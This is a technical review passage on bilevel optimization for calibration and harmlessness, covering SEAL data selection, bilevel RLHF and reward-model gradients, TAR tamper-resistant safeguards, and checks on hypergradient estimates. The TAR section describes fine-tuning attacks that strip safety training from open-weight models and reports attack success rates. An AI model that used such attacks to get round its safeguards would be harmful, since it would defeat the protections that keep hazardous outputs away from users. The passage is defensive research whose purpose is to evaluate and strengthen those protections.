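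ECE fell on all three datasets, including a drop from 26.6% to 8.0% on CIFAR-100. The method also improved accuracy and log loss slightly when one network predicted 40 facial attributes at once. But with a WideResNet, log loss improved on both CIFAR datasets while accuracy fell, by 2.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.6 on CIFAR-100. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the ResNet101's accuracy dropped from 74.3% to 68.8%.

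The gains are hard to attribute to the two-level structure because the learning rates also differed. In the ResNet101 runs on these three datasets, standard training used a learning rate of 0.0001, while the new method used 0.001 for the body of the network and 0.00001 or 0.00005 for the final layer. The new method also cut both rates tenfold every ten epochs, a schedule that Kalampalikis and colleagues describe only for their own method. By epoch 40 of 300, the rates are so low that training has practically stopped, which could limit overconfidence by itself. The CIFAR-100 baseline also looks weak, since the much smaller ResNet18 in *Meta-Calibration* reached 77% accuracy with standard training.

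The comparison lacks a control network trained with the same schedule but equal learning rates for both parts. The closest available test used a vision transformer, another type of image network, with the body's learning rate matched to the baseline's. Log loss in that test improved only from 0.81 to 0.76, and temperature scaling also reached 0.76.

These results are evidence about learning rates and provide very little evidence for or against bilevel tuning in the sense used here. Kalampalikis and colleagues searched over two learning rates and chose them by cross-entropy on held-out data, and this search is the part of the method closest to an outer loop.

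## Tuning for harmlessness in language models

Language models take more compute to retrain than small classifiers, and harmlessness is harder to score than calibration error, which can be computed directly from a classifier's predictions. Researchers have still tried bilevel optimization for harmlessness in three ways, which differ mainly in what they tune.

| | Data weighting | Reward learning | Tamper resistance |
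|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned parameters λ | One weight per fine-tuning example | A reward model | The weights of the released model |
| Inner training | Fine-tuning on the weighted examples | Training a language model to earn reward | A simulated attacker's fine-tuning |
| Outer objective F | Log loss on trusted answers | Error in predicting people's preferences | A safety loss after the attack |
| Gradient | Penalty method, usually with a term missing | Implicit formula, penalty method or closed form | First-order MAML |

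### Weighting the fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning an aligned model on new data can undo its safety training, sometimes even when the data are harmless. SEAL, the scheme of Shen and colleagues, learns which examples to leave out. A softmax turns λ into weights σ_i that sum to 1, and the two objectives are

$$g=\frac1N\sum_{i}\sigma_i(\lambda)\,\ell(w;z_i),\qquad F=\frac1M\sum_{k}\ell(w;z_k^{\text{safe}}),$$

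where ℓ is the average log loss per token of an answer.

SEAL uses the penalty method. The first copy of the model, w, trains on the safe answers and the weighted examples, and the second, ŵ, on the weighted examples alone. For an example z_j, the update is

$$\lambda\leftarrow\lambda-a\,\bigl[\ell(w;z_j)-\ell(\hat w;z_j)\bigr]\nabla\sigma_j(\lambda),$$

with step size a. If the first copy predicts an example worse than the second does, learning the safe answers probably interferes with learning that example, so its weight falls.

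To save memory, the experiments drop the second copy and use ℓ(w; z_j) alone. The argument for this is that a large enough model can fit every example almost perfectly, so the missing loss is about zero whatever λ is. If that is wrong, the shortcut can reverse the ranking. Take two examples with equal weights:

| Example | Loss, first copy | Loss, second copy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless but unusual essay | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
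| Harmful, formulaic answer | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The full update reduces the weight on the harmful answer because that answer conflicts with the safe ones. The shortcut reduces the weight on the essay instead, because the essay is harder to predict and so has the higher loss in the first copy.

The assumption looks wrong for this kind of data. In *Bilevel Data Curation for LLM Fine-tuning*, Xiao, Xuan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on SEAL's training mix with no safe data added. Its loss on that mix was 1.27 in one set of runs and 2.07 in another. Xiao and colleagues use the same shortcut, but acknowledge that without the assumption one may have to estimate the lowest training loss and subtract it.

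### How well SEAL worked

The shortcut seems to have worked reasonably well anyway, perhaps because an aligned model already assigns low probability to harmful answers. The training mix contained 90,000 ordinary instruction-answer pairs and 22,000 potentially unsafe ones. SEAL ranked them all, kept the top 80%, and fine-tuned the original aligned model on those. GPT-4 compared the resulting model's responses with those of a model fine-tuned on the full mix, so a win rate of 50% means no difference. HEx-PHI is a set of harmful requests, and HH tests helpfulness and harmlessness together.

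| Method | Llama-3-8B, HEx-PHI | Llama-3-8B, HH | Merlinite-7B, HEx-PHI | Merlinite-7B, HH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 80% | 56.3% | 50.8% | 50.0% | 60.0% |
| DSIR (selects by word statistics) | 54.0% | 57.6% | 56.4% | 62.3% |
| SafeInstr (adds a few safety examples) | 64.5% | 58.0% | 62.9% | 64.4% |
| SEAL | 69.3% | 60.2% | 61.5% | 76.7% |
| SEAL with SafeInstr | 77.3% | 67.2% | 64.9% | 76.4% |

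SEAL did better than random selection in every column and also won slightly more than half of the comparisons on ordinary instructions. Adding 2–3% safety examples, which needs no second optimization, came fairly close to SEAL on Llama and did slightly better than SEAL on harmful requests with Merlinite.

The win rate doesn't measure how often responses are harmful, though, because a harmful response still wins if GPT-4 prefers it to another harmful one. Another problem is that the selector could do well on the outer objective just by recognizing where an example came from. The "safe" answers came from SlimOrca, a general instruction dataset that also supplied the harmless part of the training mix, while the unsafe part came from a different collection. Recognizing the source works nearly as well as recognizing harm in this test, but it would be much less useful on a dataset where the harmful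 answers look like the others.

When the fine-tuning data contained no deliberately unsafe examples, SEAL made little difference. On a Llama 2 model, it won 52.6% of comparisons on harmful requests, compared with 53.5% for random selection.

SEAL always produces its final model with a new fine-tuning run on the selected data, so it passes a test that many bilevel schemes skip. Shen and colleagues also trained selectors on two smaller models, Pythia-2.8B and Phi-3-Mini, and used the selections to fine-tune Merlinite-7B. Gains are measured in percentage points of win rate over fine-tuning on all the data.

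| Data kept | Selected by | Safety gain | Gain on ordinary instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Chance | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 80% | Pythia | 15.7 | 4.8 |
| 80% | Phi-3 | 19.1 | 5.8 |
| 20% | Chance | 15.2 | 2.9 |
| 20% | Pythia | 14.5 | 4.7 |
| 20% | Phi-3 | 14.2 | 3.3 |

When 80% of the data is kept, the learned selection clearly transfers. The Phi-3 row also matches the main Merlinite results after rounding, so both may come from the same selector. When only 20% is kept, a random selection is just as safe. Much of the safety gain at that size apparently comes from fine-tuning on less data, which does less damage regardless of which examples remain. Tests of data-weighting schemes therefore need a random baseline of the same size.

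### Rewriting answers instead of dropping them

Dropping an example discards its question along with the bad answer. Xiao and colleagues instead keep some of the questions and have the current model write new answers during training. They multiply each new answer's loss by π_now/π_old, where π_old is the probability the model gave the answer when it wrote it and π_now is the probability it gives now. The idea is that training on trusted data should make good answers more likely, but the ratio doesn't measure whether an answer is harmful.

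The experiments used the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, with results averaged over four runs. "Direct mixing" weights the two losses equally instead of learning how to weight them. The safe data came from BlueOrca, a set of safe answers drawn from SlimOrca.

| Method | Loss on safe data | Loss on selected training data |
|---|---|---|
| Direct mixing | 0.88 | 1.31 |
| Learned weights | 0.85 | 1.25 |
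| Learned weights, rewriting a random 10% | 0.83 | 1.20 |
| Learned weights, rewriting the lowest-ranked 10% | 0.82 | 1.02 |

The improvement on safe data is consistent but small. The loss in the last column is harder to interpret, because a model could lower it either by predicting its own rewritten answers well or by getting better at predicting the unsafe answers that remain. Neither would show that the model refuses harmful requests, and the paper's main text doesn't report a harmful-response rate. The safety runs also generated only one new answer per question, so they provide little evidence about choosing among several.

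The main text also doesn't describe training a new model with the final weights, so the scores seem to belong to the copy that trained partly on F. Direct mixing had the same advantage, but the scores are still weak evidence for the learned weights.

Xiao and colleagues also prove that the best learned weights beat direct mixing once the mixture is weighted heavily enough toward the low-quality data. But they define "best" using the optimistic rule, so λ could put all the weight on one harmless example and still be scored by the lowest-F model that fits it. Ordinary fine-tuning on that example would probably not find that model.

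### Why a reward model's data depend on the policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model (the "policy") to produce responses that a reward model scores highly. If the reward model keeps learning from comparisons of the policy's new responses, RLHF is a bilevel problem. Here λ is the reward model, the inner problem trains the policy, and F is the reward model's log loss on pairs of responses that the trained policy generates.

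As in the earlier reinforcement-learning tests, λ therefore changes the data as well as the trained model. Let p(y; w) be the probability that the policy generates a pair y, and ℓ(λ; y) the reward model's expected loss on it. Then

$$F(\lambda)=\sum_y p\bigl(y;w^*(\lambda)\bigr)\,\ell(\lambda;y).$$

Both factors depend on λ, so the product rule gives two terms. Since the derivative of p is p times the derivative of log p,

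$$\frac{dF}{d\lambda}=\mathbb E_y\bigl[\nabla_\lambda\ell(\lambda;y)\bigr]+\mathbb E_y\Bigl[\ell(\lambda;y)\Bigl(\frac{dw^*}{d\lambda}\Bigr)^{\!\top}\nabla_w\log p(y;w^*)\Bigr].$$

The first term fits the reward model to the collected pairs. The second accounts for how a different reward would change those pairs. Standard RLHF treats the pairs as fixed, so it keeps only the first, direct term, as first-order DARTS does.

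Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) argue in *PARL* that this omission gives the wrong objective and a misaligned policy. It certainly gives the wrong gradient of F, but that doesn't establish whether F is the right objective.

### When the missing term makes things worse

Suppose a model can give a safe or a harmful response, each with probability 50% before training. The reward model gives the safe response λ more reward. With the usual penalty for drifting from the original model, set to strength 1, the trained policy gives the harmful response with probability p = 1/(1 + e^λ). People always prefer the safe response, and they choose at random if both responses are of the same kind. The outer objective is

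$$F=2p(1-p)\,\ln(1+e^{-\lambda})+\bigl[1-2p(1-p)\bigr]\ln 2 .$$

| λ | Harmful responses | F |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.693 |
| 1.2 | 23% | 0.540 |
| 3 | 5% | 0.635 |
| 6 | 0.2% | 0.690 |

The exact gradient leads to λ ≈ 1.2, where the policy gives harmful responses 23% of the time. A policy that is always safe generates pairs of equally good responses, so which one is preferred is random and can't be predicted. Its F is therefore no better than the untrained model's. Without the second term, λ keeps rising and harmful responses gradually disappear.

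This result holds beyond these particular numbers. Log loss is a proper score, so if the reward model outputs people's true preference probabilities, the first term is zero for any set of pairs. The second term usually isn't zero, because the policy can still move toward pairs that are easier to predict. So if the reward model can represent people's preferences exactly, ignoring the policy's influence on the data does no harm at the right answer, while including it pushes λ away from that answer.

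The second term may still be useful. A real reward model can't fit everything, so it matters which responses the policy will produce. Early in training, pairs with a clear difference may also teach the reward model more. But anyone who adds the term for safety should put the policy's own harmfulness into F, instead of only the reward model's prediction error.

### Results for bilevel RLHF

Chakraborty and colleagues estimated the second term with the implicit formula, after a limited number of policy updates. They tested their method on three simulated robot tasks, using a program in place of the human judge, and averaged the results over five runs. It learned faster than two earlier methods and needed up to 63% fewer samples. They also checked the robot's behavior for reward hacking and found that it opened the door as intended.

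The Hessian printed in the paper is also incomplete. It averages the second derivatives of the log-probabilities but leaves out the products of their first derivatives, which are part of the second derivative of an expected reward. As a result, adding a constant to every reward changes the printed Hessian, even though it can't change the true one.

*Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF* (Shen, Yang and Chen, 2024) avoids the Hessian by penalizing the gap between the reward the policy earns and the most it could earn under the current reward model. The policy is then a free variable, and its effect on the data enters through an ordinary policy gradient. The method was tested on three Atari games, with preferences generated from the game score. On one game it did about as well as standard RLHF, with steadier training, and on the other two it did better.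 These experiments are useful tests of the optimization, but they don't include a language model or harmful requests.

Ding, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *SAIL*, do use language models, and they remove the inner problem altogether. With a penalty of strength β for drifting from the original model π₀, the best policy π satisfies

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x),$$

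where x is the prompt and Z(x) is the same for every response to it. Substituting this into F leaves an objective in the policy alone, because Z cancels when two responses are compared. One part of its gradient is the gradient of direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard method for training on preference pairs. The other part is the term that standard RLHF leaves out.

This reduction is exact if the policy can represent the best response to every reward, so there is no hypergradient to truncate. However, the experiments add the extra gradient to DPO with a coefficient of 0.2 or 0.3 and draw at most 40% of the data from the new distributions, so they optimize a blend rather than the reduced objective itself. When the model generates and judges its own responses, training could become unstable if the share of new data exceeded 0.3 or the gradient coefficient exceeded 0.4. A small coefficient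 should also limit the problem in the two-response example.

Ding and colleagues tested the method on a model with half a billion weights, trained on preferences about both helpfulness and harmlessness. The best version raised the win rate by 11.6 percentage points over DPO and took 86% longer. The win rate doesn't separate harmlessness from helpfulness, and the tests on larger models, with 3.8 and 8 billion weights, used a dataset about general response quality. The results are therefore decent evidence that the method produces preferred responses, but very little evidence about harm.

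Work on this reduction continued in 2026. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* extends it from pairs of responses to rankings of several and keeps the extra gradient term. *Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models* allows for errors in the preference labels while the policy generates its own data. *On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment* points out that the original method had no formal convergence guarantee.

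### Safeguards meant to survive fine-tuning

Anyone can fine-tune a model whose weights are public, and a little fine-tuning often removes its safeguards. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, train against this directly with a method called TAR. λ is the released model's weights, the inner problem is an attacker's fine-tuning run, and

$$F(\lambda)=c\;\mathbb E_{\text{attack}}\bigl[L_{\text{safety}}(\text{attack}(\lambda))\bigr]+L_{\text{retain}}(\lambda).$$

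The second loss preserves the model's general abilities, and c sets the balance. TAR computes the safety gradient at the attacked weights and applies it unchanged to the starting weights, as first-order MAML does. TAR measures the safety loss at several points during each 64-step simulated attack, so one run represents attacks of different lengths.

The choice of safety loss mattered a great deal. Tamirisa and colleagues tried the obvious choice for hazardous knowledge, which is to make the attacker's own loss as high as possible. The trained model seemed resistant only at the start of an attack. The attacker's loss rose sharply in the first few steps and then quickly fell.

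An average over steps can hide this. If the attacker's loss is 100 at the first of 16 checkpoints and 2 at the others, the average is 8.1, which is higher than if the loss were 7 at every checkpoint. The runs capped the loss, though, so averaging may not be the whole explanation. The first-order gradient could also have contributed, but the experiments don't compare it with an exact gradient.

They switched to maximizing entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its predictions over possible next tokens. With this loss, the simulated attacker eventually made no progress at any step. For refusals, they used the DPO loss instead, so that the model would still prefer refusing after the attack.

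The tests used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. The first three columns give accuracy on multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge, on which random guessing would score 25%.

| Field | No safeguard | Best earlier method, after attacks | TAR, after attacks | General knowledge, before → after TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
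| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 61.3% | 35.2% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 44.3% | 27.1% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 41.3% | 28.6% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

TAR kept accuracy much closer to guessing than the earlier methods did, but it considerably reduced general knowledge. The balance c controls part of this reduction. In biosecurity, raising c from 1 to 4 lowered accuracy after attacks from 39.9% to 35.2% and general knowledge from 62.5% to 54.7%.

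Low accuracy after an attack can also mean that the attack broke the model. In the attacks that TAR withstood, the attacked model's general knowledge was low too. Tamirisa and colleagues consider this the attacker's problem, which is reasonable for security. But the test then measures whether the attacker ends up with a useful model, not whether the safeguard removed only one kind of knowledge.

The results for refusing harmful requests are much weaker. After fine-tuning attacks, 63.9% of attempts to get a harmful response succeeded against TAR (the paper's text gives 61.7%), compared with 72.5% for the ordinary refusal-trained model. A score for conversational ability fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

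Outside researchers later stress-tested the protection and found it less consistent than the first results suggested. Tamirisa and colleagues confirmed part of this in their own tests.

### Which distortions the experiments could detect

| Check | SEAL | Rewritten answers | Bilevel RLHF | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New training run from the final λ | Yes, including on another model | None described | None described | Yes, each test attack is one |
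| Longer training than simulated | Not isolated | No | No | Yes, 64 steps against 500 or more |
| Approximate gradient compared with the exact one | No | No | No | No |
| Harm measured directly | Partly, by GPT-4's preference | No, only losses | No | Yes, by attack success and test questions |

TAR has the best evidence on horizon length. Tamirisa and colleagues simulated attacks of 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps during training and tested each version against a 1,000-step attack. Longer simulations gave longer-lasting protection, as expected if they reduce short-horizon bias. However, the test attacks weren't entirely independent of the training. The researchers added some test attacks because those attacks had broken earlier versions, and then trained against a similar attack. That training lowered average biosecurity accuracy after attacks from 44.9% to 35.2%, so the result depends heavily on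 which attacks the outer loop includes.

The missing gradient comparisons are a bigger gap than they may seem. In SEAL, running both the full update and the shortcut on a few thousand examples would show how often their rankings differ, and would need only enough extra memory for a second copy of a small model. In TAR, computing an exact gradient through 8 steps of a small model could show whether the loss or the approximation caused the early spike.

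The main results don't include how often the models refuse harmless requests that sound risky. A model that refuses everything would score badly on ordinary instructions and general knowledge, but those scores could easily fail to show a moderate rise in refusals.

SEAL's results support the fairly modest claim that, on a mix of ordinary and unsafe data from different sources, learned selection gives safer responses than random selection of the same size, as long as most of the data is kept. TAR resisted many fine-tuning attacks in the hazardous-knowledge tests, but showed only a small improvement in refusals. The evidence for bilevel RLHF is about learning preferences efficiently, so a claim about harmlessness would need experiments that measure harmlessness separately.

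## Testing whether the intended objective was optimized

Every outer run produces two curves, one for the outer loss F and one for the size of the estimated hypergradient. A good result on both is weak evidence that the run found the right λ. F can fall because the weights are still training, or because λ compensates for training that stops too early. And since descent stops wherever the *estimated* hypergradient is zero, that estimate shrinks in a biased run too. Three runs on earlier toy problems look equally successful:

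| Run | F during the run | Final estimated hypergradient | F after full training | True hypergradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steep and flat direction, exact | 0.500 → 0.250 | 0 | 0.250 | 0 |
| Steep and flat direction, K = 10 | 0.500 → 0.485 | 0 | 0.485 | −0.97 |
| One weight, T = 10 | 0.500 → 0 | 0 | 0.143 | 0.54 |

Only the last two columns show which runs went wrong, and filling them in takes extra work. The eight tests below are ordered roughly from least to most work. A "full run" means training a model for as long as the final model will train.

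### Measure scores that the outer loop never used

This test needs no new training. It compares the untuned and tuned models on measures that F doesn't contain. For calibration, these could be log loss, adaptive calibration error and ECE within each class. For harmlessness, the test uses a different judge, unseen types of attack, and harmless requests that sound risky. It then repeats the measurements on changed data. λ passes if the other measures of the same property also improve and no measure gets worse by more than a limit set beforehand.

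Changing the test data can reverse which of two methods is better calibrated. On clean CIFAR-10 images, Bohdal and colleagues measured an ECE of 1.37% for tuned smoothing and 2.22% for a focal loss that adapts γ to each prediction. On corrupted images, the averages were 13.79% for tuned smoothing and 11.33% for the focal loss.

Karpukhin and Savchenko (2026), in *AlignedHPO*, tuned the parameters of a face-recognition loss with a one-step hypergradient. Their F is a smooth version of AUC, the probability that two photos of the same person get a higher similarity score than two photos of different people. They tuned on one benchmark at a time and measured accuracy (in percent) on all three:

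| Tuned on | LFW | AgeDB-30 | CFP-FP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (fixed settings) | 97.68 | 86.37 | 87.34 |
| LFW | 97.15 | 84.33 | 86.63 |
| AgeDB-30 | 96.98 | 85.87 | 79.44 |
| CFP-FP | 96.68 | 82.45 | 89.26 |

Only tuning on CFP-FP improved accuracy on the benchmark used for tuning, and it lowered accuracy on the other two. A variant of the method that ignores gradient length showed the same pattern. Across both versions, all 12 scores on benchmarks not used for tuning were lower than with fixed settings, as were four of the six scores on the benchmarks used for tuning. The table has no error bars, but 12 drops out of 12, including one of nearly 8 points, are hard to attribute to chance.

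The test doesn't identify the cause of a failure, which here could be the one-step hypergradient, the difference between AUC and accuracy, or a loss that suits only one kind of photo. A run can also pass with a badly chosen λ, since even the K = 10 run in the first table improved F a little.

### Compare hypergradients on a small model

Shrink the model until it is affordable to differentiate through all of training. Then compute the exact hypergradient G and the approximate one Ĝ at the same λ, with the same data and seeds, and compare their lengths and their directions. The usual measure of direction is cosine similarity,

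$$\cos(\hat G,G)=\frac{\hat G^{\top}G}{\|\hat G\|\,\|G\|}.$$

A value of 1 means the directions match. If it is negative, a small descent step based on Ĝ raises F.

It matters where along the outer run the comparison takes place. In the problem with a steep and a flat direction, K = 10 gives:

| λ | True hypergradient | Ten-step estimate | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | −0.01 | 1 |
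| 0.2 | −0.60 | +0.12 | −1 |
| 0.8 | +0.60 | +0.52 | 1 |

With a single λ, cosine similarity only compares signs. The signs differ everywhere between λ = 0.015, where the run stops, and the optimum at 0.5. Someone who checked only the starting point would see a cosine of 1, although the estimate there is a hundred times too small. Shaban and colleagues computed the cosine throughout their outer runs. When the task was to recognize characters from one example, it was always positive but seemed to decline slightly over time, which is another reason to check late in the run.

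The estimate passes if its cosine with the true hypergradient is clearly positive wherever the true hypergradient is well away from zero, and if the true hypergradient is nearly zero by the end. Noise limits how high the cosine can get: if a hypergradient with many components contains as much noise as signal, two independent exact computations have a cosine of only about 0.5. Exact hypergradients from different batches should therefore be compared first, to give a benchmark for the approximate one.

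Rounding errors can also change the gradient's direction. *More Bits Won't Fix It* (2026) documents this for ordinary gradients of the language model Gemma-4. On text prompts, gradients computed with 16-bit and 32-bit numbers had a cosine similarity of only 0.29. On image prompts, even the 32-bit gradient was unstable, and noise of relative size 10⁻⁷ lowered its cosine similarity with the original to 0.53. Hypergradients also involve second derivatives, so numerical precision is worth checking before attributing an error to K.

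A preliminary test on a problem with a known answer takes fewer resources. Karpukhin and Savchenko gave one class a weight of 0.8 in the outer loss and started its weight in the training loss at 0.5. In five runs of a one-dimensional classifier, the learned weight rose toward 0.8, and the outer loss reached about 0.20, the same as with a fixed weight of 0.8. With the weight left at 0.5, the outer loss was about 0.26. This test is good for catching sign errors and other bugs, but such a small classifier can't have many flat directions.

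The small-model test has the same weakness, because a larger model may have flat directions that the small one lacks. If T is too short, an exact hypergradient over T steps is the gradient of the wrong objective. If both hypergradients use the same data split, they share its sampling error. Zhou and colleagues computed hypergradients for two penalty strengths in a small regression problem, repeated this 100 times with different random seeds, and found that the hypergradients varied widely across data splits. Averaging the comparison over several splits makes it more representative.

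### Check the estimate against full training runs

A finite difference estimates the true hypergradient without any second derivatives. Train one model at λ + δ and another at λ − δ, both for a full run, and compute

$$\frac{F(\lambda+\delta)-F(\lambda-\delta)}{2\delta}.$$

When the training objective has one steep and one flat direction, training at λ = 0.25 gives F = 0.3125, and training at λ = 0.15 gives F = 0.3725. The finite difference is therefore −0.60, so the ten-step estimate of the derivative at λ = 0.2, which is +0.12, has the wrong sign.

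The two runs should share initial weights, batch order and every other random choice. Suppose F varies between seeds with a standard deviation s, and runs at the two settings have a correlation r when they share a seed. With n pairs of runs, the standard error of the finite difference is

$$\frac{s}{\delta}\sqrt{\frac{1-r}{2n}}.$$

For s = 0.02, δ = 0.05 and three pairs, the standard error is 0.16 without shared seeds and 0.05 if sharing seeds gives a correlation of r = 0.9. If training is chaotic, r is close to zero and sharing seeds won't help much.

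The step δ should be about as large as the changes the outer loop makes to λ, because a gradient can be correct over much smaller steps and still be useless at that size. In *More Bits Won't Fix It*, the change in loss for a step of length 10⁻⁵ was between 33% and 118% of what the 32-bit gradient predicted. At 10⁻⁴, it was 18% or less of the prediction on three of five prompts, and on one of those three it had the opposite sign.

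If λ has thousands of components, two runs per component take too much compute. One can instead shift λ along the estimated hypergradient and along a few random directions, which can reveal a component that the estimate misses. For example, if the true hypergradient is (−1, −1) and the estimate is (−1, 0), the prediction along the estimated direction is correct, but the outer loop never adjusts the second parameter. *Differentiable Surrogate for Detector Simulation and Design with Diffusion Models* (2026) checks gradients for two dimensions of a particle detector against finite differences from a physics simulator. It also reports cosine similarity, because comparing one component at a time doesn't guarantee that the whole gradient points the right way.

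The estimate passes if its ratio to the finite difference is positive and roughly the same in every direction. A ratio of 0.1 everywhere only slows the outer loop, but a mix of 1 and 0.01 changes where it stops. At the final λ, the finite difference should be close to zero. This test can detect errors from both truncation and short horizons, but only near the λ tested. It doesn't check whether F is a good surrogate for the safety target, so a poor one can pass. Measuring the safety target in the same runs helps catch this and takes very little extra compute.

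### Retrain from scratch

Freeze the final λ and train new models from several sets of initial weights. Then train a second group while replaying the saved schedule of λ. For a score S where lower is better, the share of the improvement that survives is

$$\frac{S_{\text{untuned}}-S_{\text{retrained}}}{S_{\text{untuned}}-S_{\text{tuned}}}.$$

λ passes if this share is close to 1 and doesn't depend much on the initial weights. For the per-class smoothing levels on CIFAR-100, the share was (8.79 − 6.37)/(8.79 − 3.43), or 45%.

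| Final λ | Replayed schedule | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | The learned loss is reusable |
| Fails | Works | The improvement depends on the path of λ |
| Works | Fails | The earlier values suited only the original run |
| Fails | Fails | The improvement belongs to one set of weights, or was luck |

A successful replay does not rule out overfitting, because the schedule can carry information from the outer-loop data into the new weights, as the changing synthetic images did in Vicol and colleagues' work. Both groups of retrained models therefore need fresh test data.

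Retraining shows whether an improvement is reproducible, but not whether a larger one was available. In the K = 10 run, λ = 0.015 gives F = 0.485 both during the run and after retraining, so this λ passes the retraining test even though it is far from the optimum.

### Shift λ to either side

To see whether λ is at a minimum, train full runs slightly below and above it, using the same seeds. For the K = 10 run, a shift of 0.1 gives:

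| λ | F after full training |
|---|---|
| −0.085 | 0.592 |
| 0.015 (learned) | 0.485 |
| 0.115 | 0.398 |

F is clearly lower on one side, so λ fails. A parabola through the three points has its minimum at 0.5, the correct answer. (It is exact here only because F is quadratic.)

The shift has to be large enough to change F by more than the noise. At the true optimum of this problem, a shift of 0.1 raises F by only 0.01, but a shift of 0.3 raises it by 0.09. λ passes if increasing it and decreasing it both raise F by more than the noise.

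If λ has many components, one can scale the learned change from the untuned values, training at 0.5 and 1.5 times that change. One can also shuffle the learned values randomly among the classes or examples. If training with the shuffled values works just as well, only the distribution of the values matters, not which class or example gets which value.

Recording the safety target along with F helps locate the fault. If λ minimizes F but not the safety target, the surrogate is at fault. If λ doesn't minimize F after full training, repeating the test with only T training steps helps narrow down the cause. If λ minimizes F in the shorter test, the problem is probably the short horizon; otherwise, it is probably the hypergradient. The test's main limitation is that λ might be only a local minimum, with a better setting much further away. If λ has many components, most directions also remain untested.

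### Change K, T and the damping

One test is to run the outer loop again with a larger K, a larger T or less damping. Starting these runs from the λ already learned saves compute. Two doublings of K are more informative than one, which can be misleading, as in the problem with a flat direction. For comparison, the middle column uses the earlier one-weight problem with a small penalty on λ.

| K | Learned λ, one weight with a penalty | Learned λ, steep and flat direction |
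|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.867 | 0.015 |
| 20 | 0.898 | 0.022 |
| 40 | 0.908 | 0.038 |
| Exact | 0.909 | 0.500 |

λ passes the convergence test if successive changes shrink quickly and the remaining change would be too small to matter. In the one-weight problem, the changes shrink from 0.031 to 0.010. With the flat direction, they grow from 0.007 to 0.016, so λ is far from converging.

The number of training steps (T) and the number of terms in the Neumann series (K) should be tested separately. In the method that Das and colleagues analyze for learning data weights, one number sets both, so raising it reduces two errors at once. Adding training steps without differentiating through them changes only T.

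A related check is to change how the Hessian is approximated. *Under the Influence* (2026) does this for influence scores, which estimate how much each training example affects the model's loss on a given query. These scores are closely related to the hypergradient for example weights. The paper compares scores computed with three approximations, the simplest being the identity matrix, by measuring how well they correlate. A high correlation would mean that a better approximation makes little difference to which examples look useful.

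λ can also move without anything being wrong. Vicol and colleagues tuned the target values of 13 synthetic points so that a regression fitted to them would pass through one real point. Different values of K led to different targets, but all of them solved the problem. With more tuned parameters than the outer objective can determine, a changed λ is a reason to compare the retrained models and not a failure in itself.

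The test can also miss a bias. If the curvature in the flat direction were 10⁻⁶ instead of 0.01, λ would stay below 0.00001 for all three values of K. Any real outer loop would have more noise than that, so λ would appear to have converged.

### Swap in an ordinary outer objective

One test is to replace the safety objective with an ordinary one, such as cross-entropy on the same held-out examples, and keep the rest of the scheme unchanged. The safety objective passes if it gives a clearly better safety score. When Bohdal and colleagues made this swap on CIFAR-10, cross-entropy gave an expected calibration error of 1.54 ± 0.15%, compared with 1.37 ± 0.12% for their calibration objective (mean ± standard deviation over three runs).

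The difference is 0.17, and its standard error is √((0.15² + 0.12²)/3) ≈ 0.11, so the two objectives are about 1.5 standard errors apart. Allowing for the small sample, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.14 to 0.48, so the calibration objective could be slightly worse than cross-entropy or considerably better.

The number of runs needed per objective is roughly

$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2)}{\Delta^2},$$

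where Δ is the true difference and the σ's are the standard deviations. The constants correspond to a test at the 5% level with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size Δ.

| Dataset | Cross-entropy | Calibration objective | Difference in standard errors | Runs needed for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1.54 ± 0.15 | 1.37 ± 0.12 | 1.5 | about 10 |
| CIFAR-100 | 4.66 ± 0.36 | 3.43 ± 0.56 | 3.2 | about 3 |

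At 10.1 hours per run, the CIFAR-10 comparison would take about 200 hours. Shared seeds could reduce this, since five to seven pairs would be enough if paired runs had a correlation of 0.5. These numbers are rough, because a standard deviation from three runs can easily be off by a factor of two, which changes the required number of runs by a factor of four.

For harmlessness, a larger test set can't replace additional training runs. Suppose the rate of harmful responses is about 5% and varies between runs with a standard deviation of one percentage point. Detecting a one-point difference between two objectives then takes about 23 runs per objective with 1,000 test requests per run, and still about 16 with 10,000.

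This test measures only how much the safety objective adds. If cross-entropy does equally well, λ may still be good, because cross-entropy is a proper score and so also rewards calibration. If both runs use the same truncated hypergradient, both may stop far from the optimum.

### Compare with a simple search at equal compute

The alternative should get as much compute as the outer loop used, including any failed attempts to get it working. For ResNet18, one run of tuned smoothing takes somewhat longer than three full runs at fixed smoothing levels. When more parameters are tuned, random search is a better baseline. The chance that at least one of n random settings is in the best tenth is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 65% for 10 settings and 88% for 20.

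The search should choose λ on the selection set and report its score on fresh data, because the best of 20 noisy scores is partly due to luck. The tuned λ passes if its improvement on the fresh data is larger than the noise.

*Bilevel Optimization of Topology and Hyperparameters (BOTH)* includes such a comparison, between hypergradients and Bayesian optimization, for tuning four settings of a program that designs load-bearing structures. Bayesian optimization fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to pick the next settings to try. With the budget measured in inner training steps and at least 20 runs per method, hypergradients reached a lower outer loss. But hypergradients produced a warm-started schedule, while Bayesian optimization tested fixed settings from scratch. The comparison is fair for someone who needs one good design, but less so for someone who wants settings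 to reuse.

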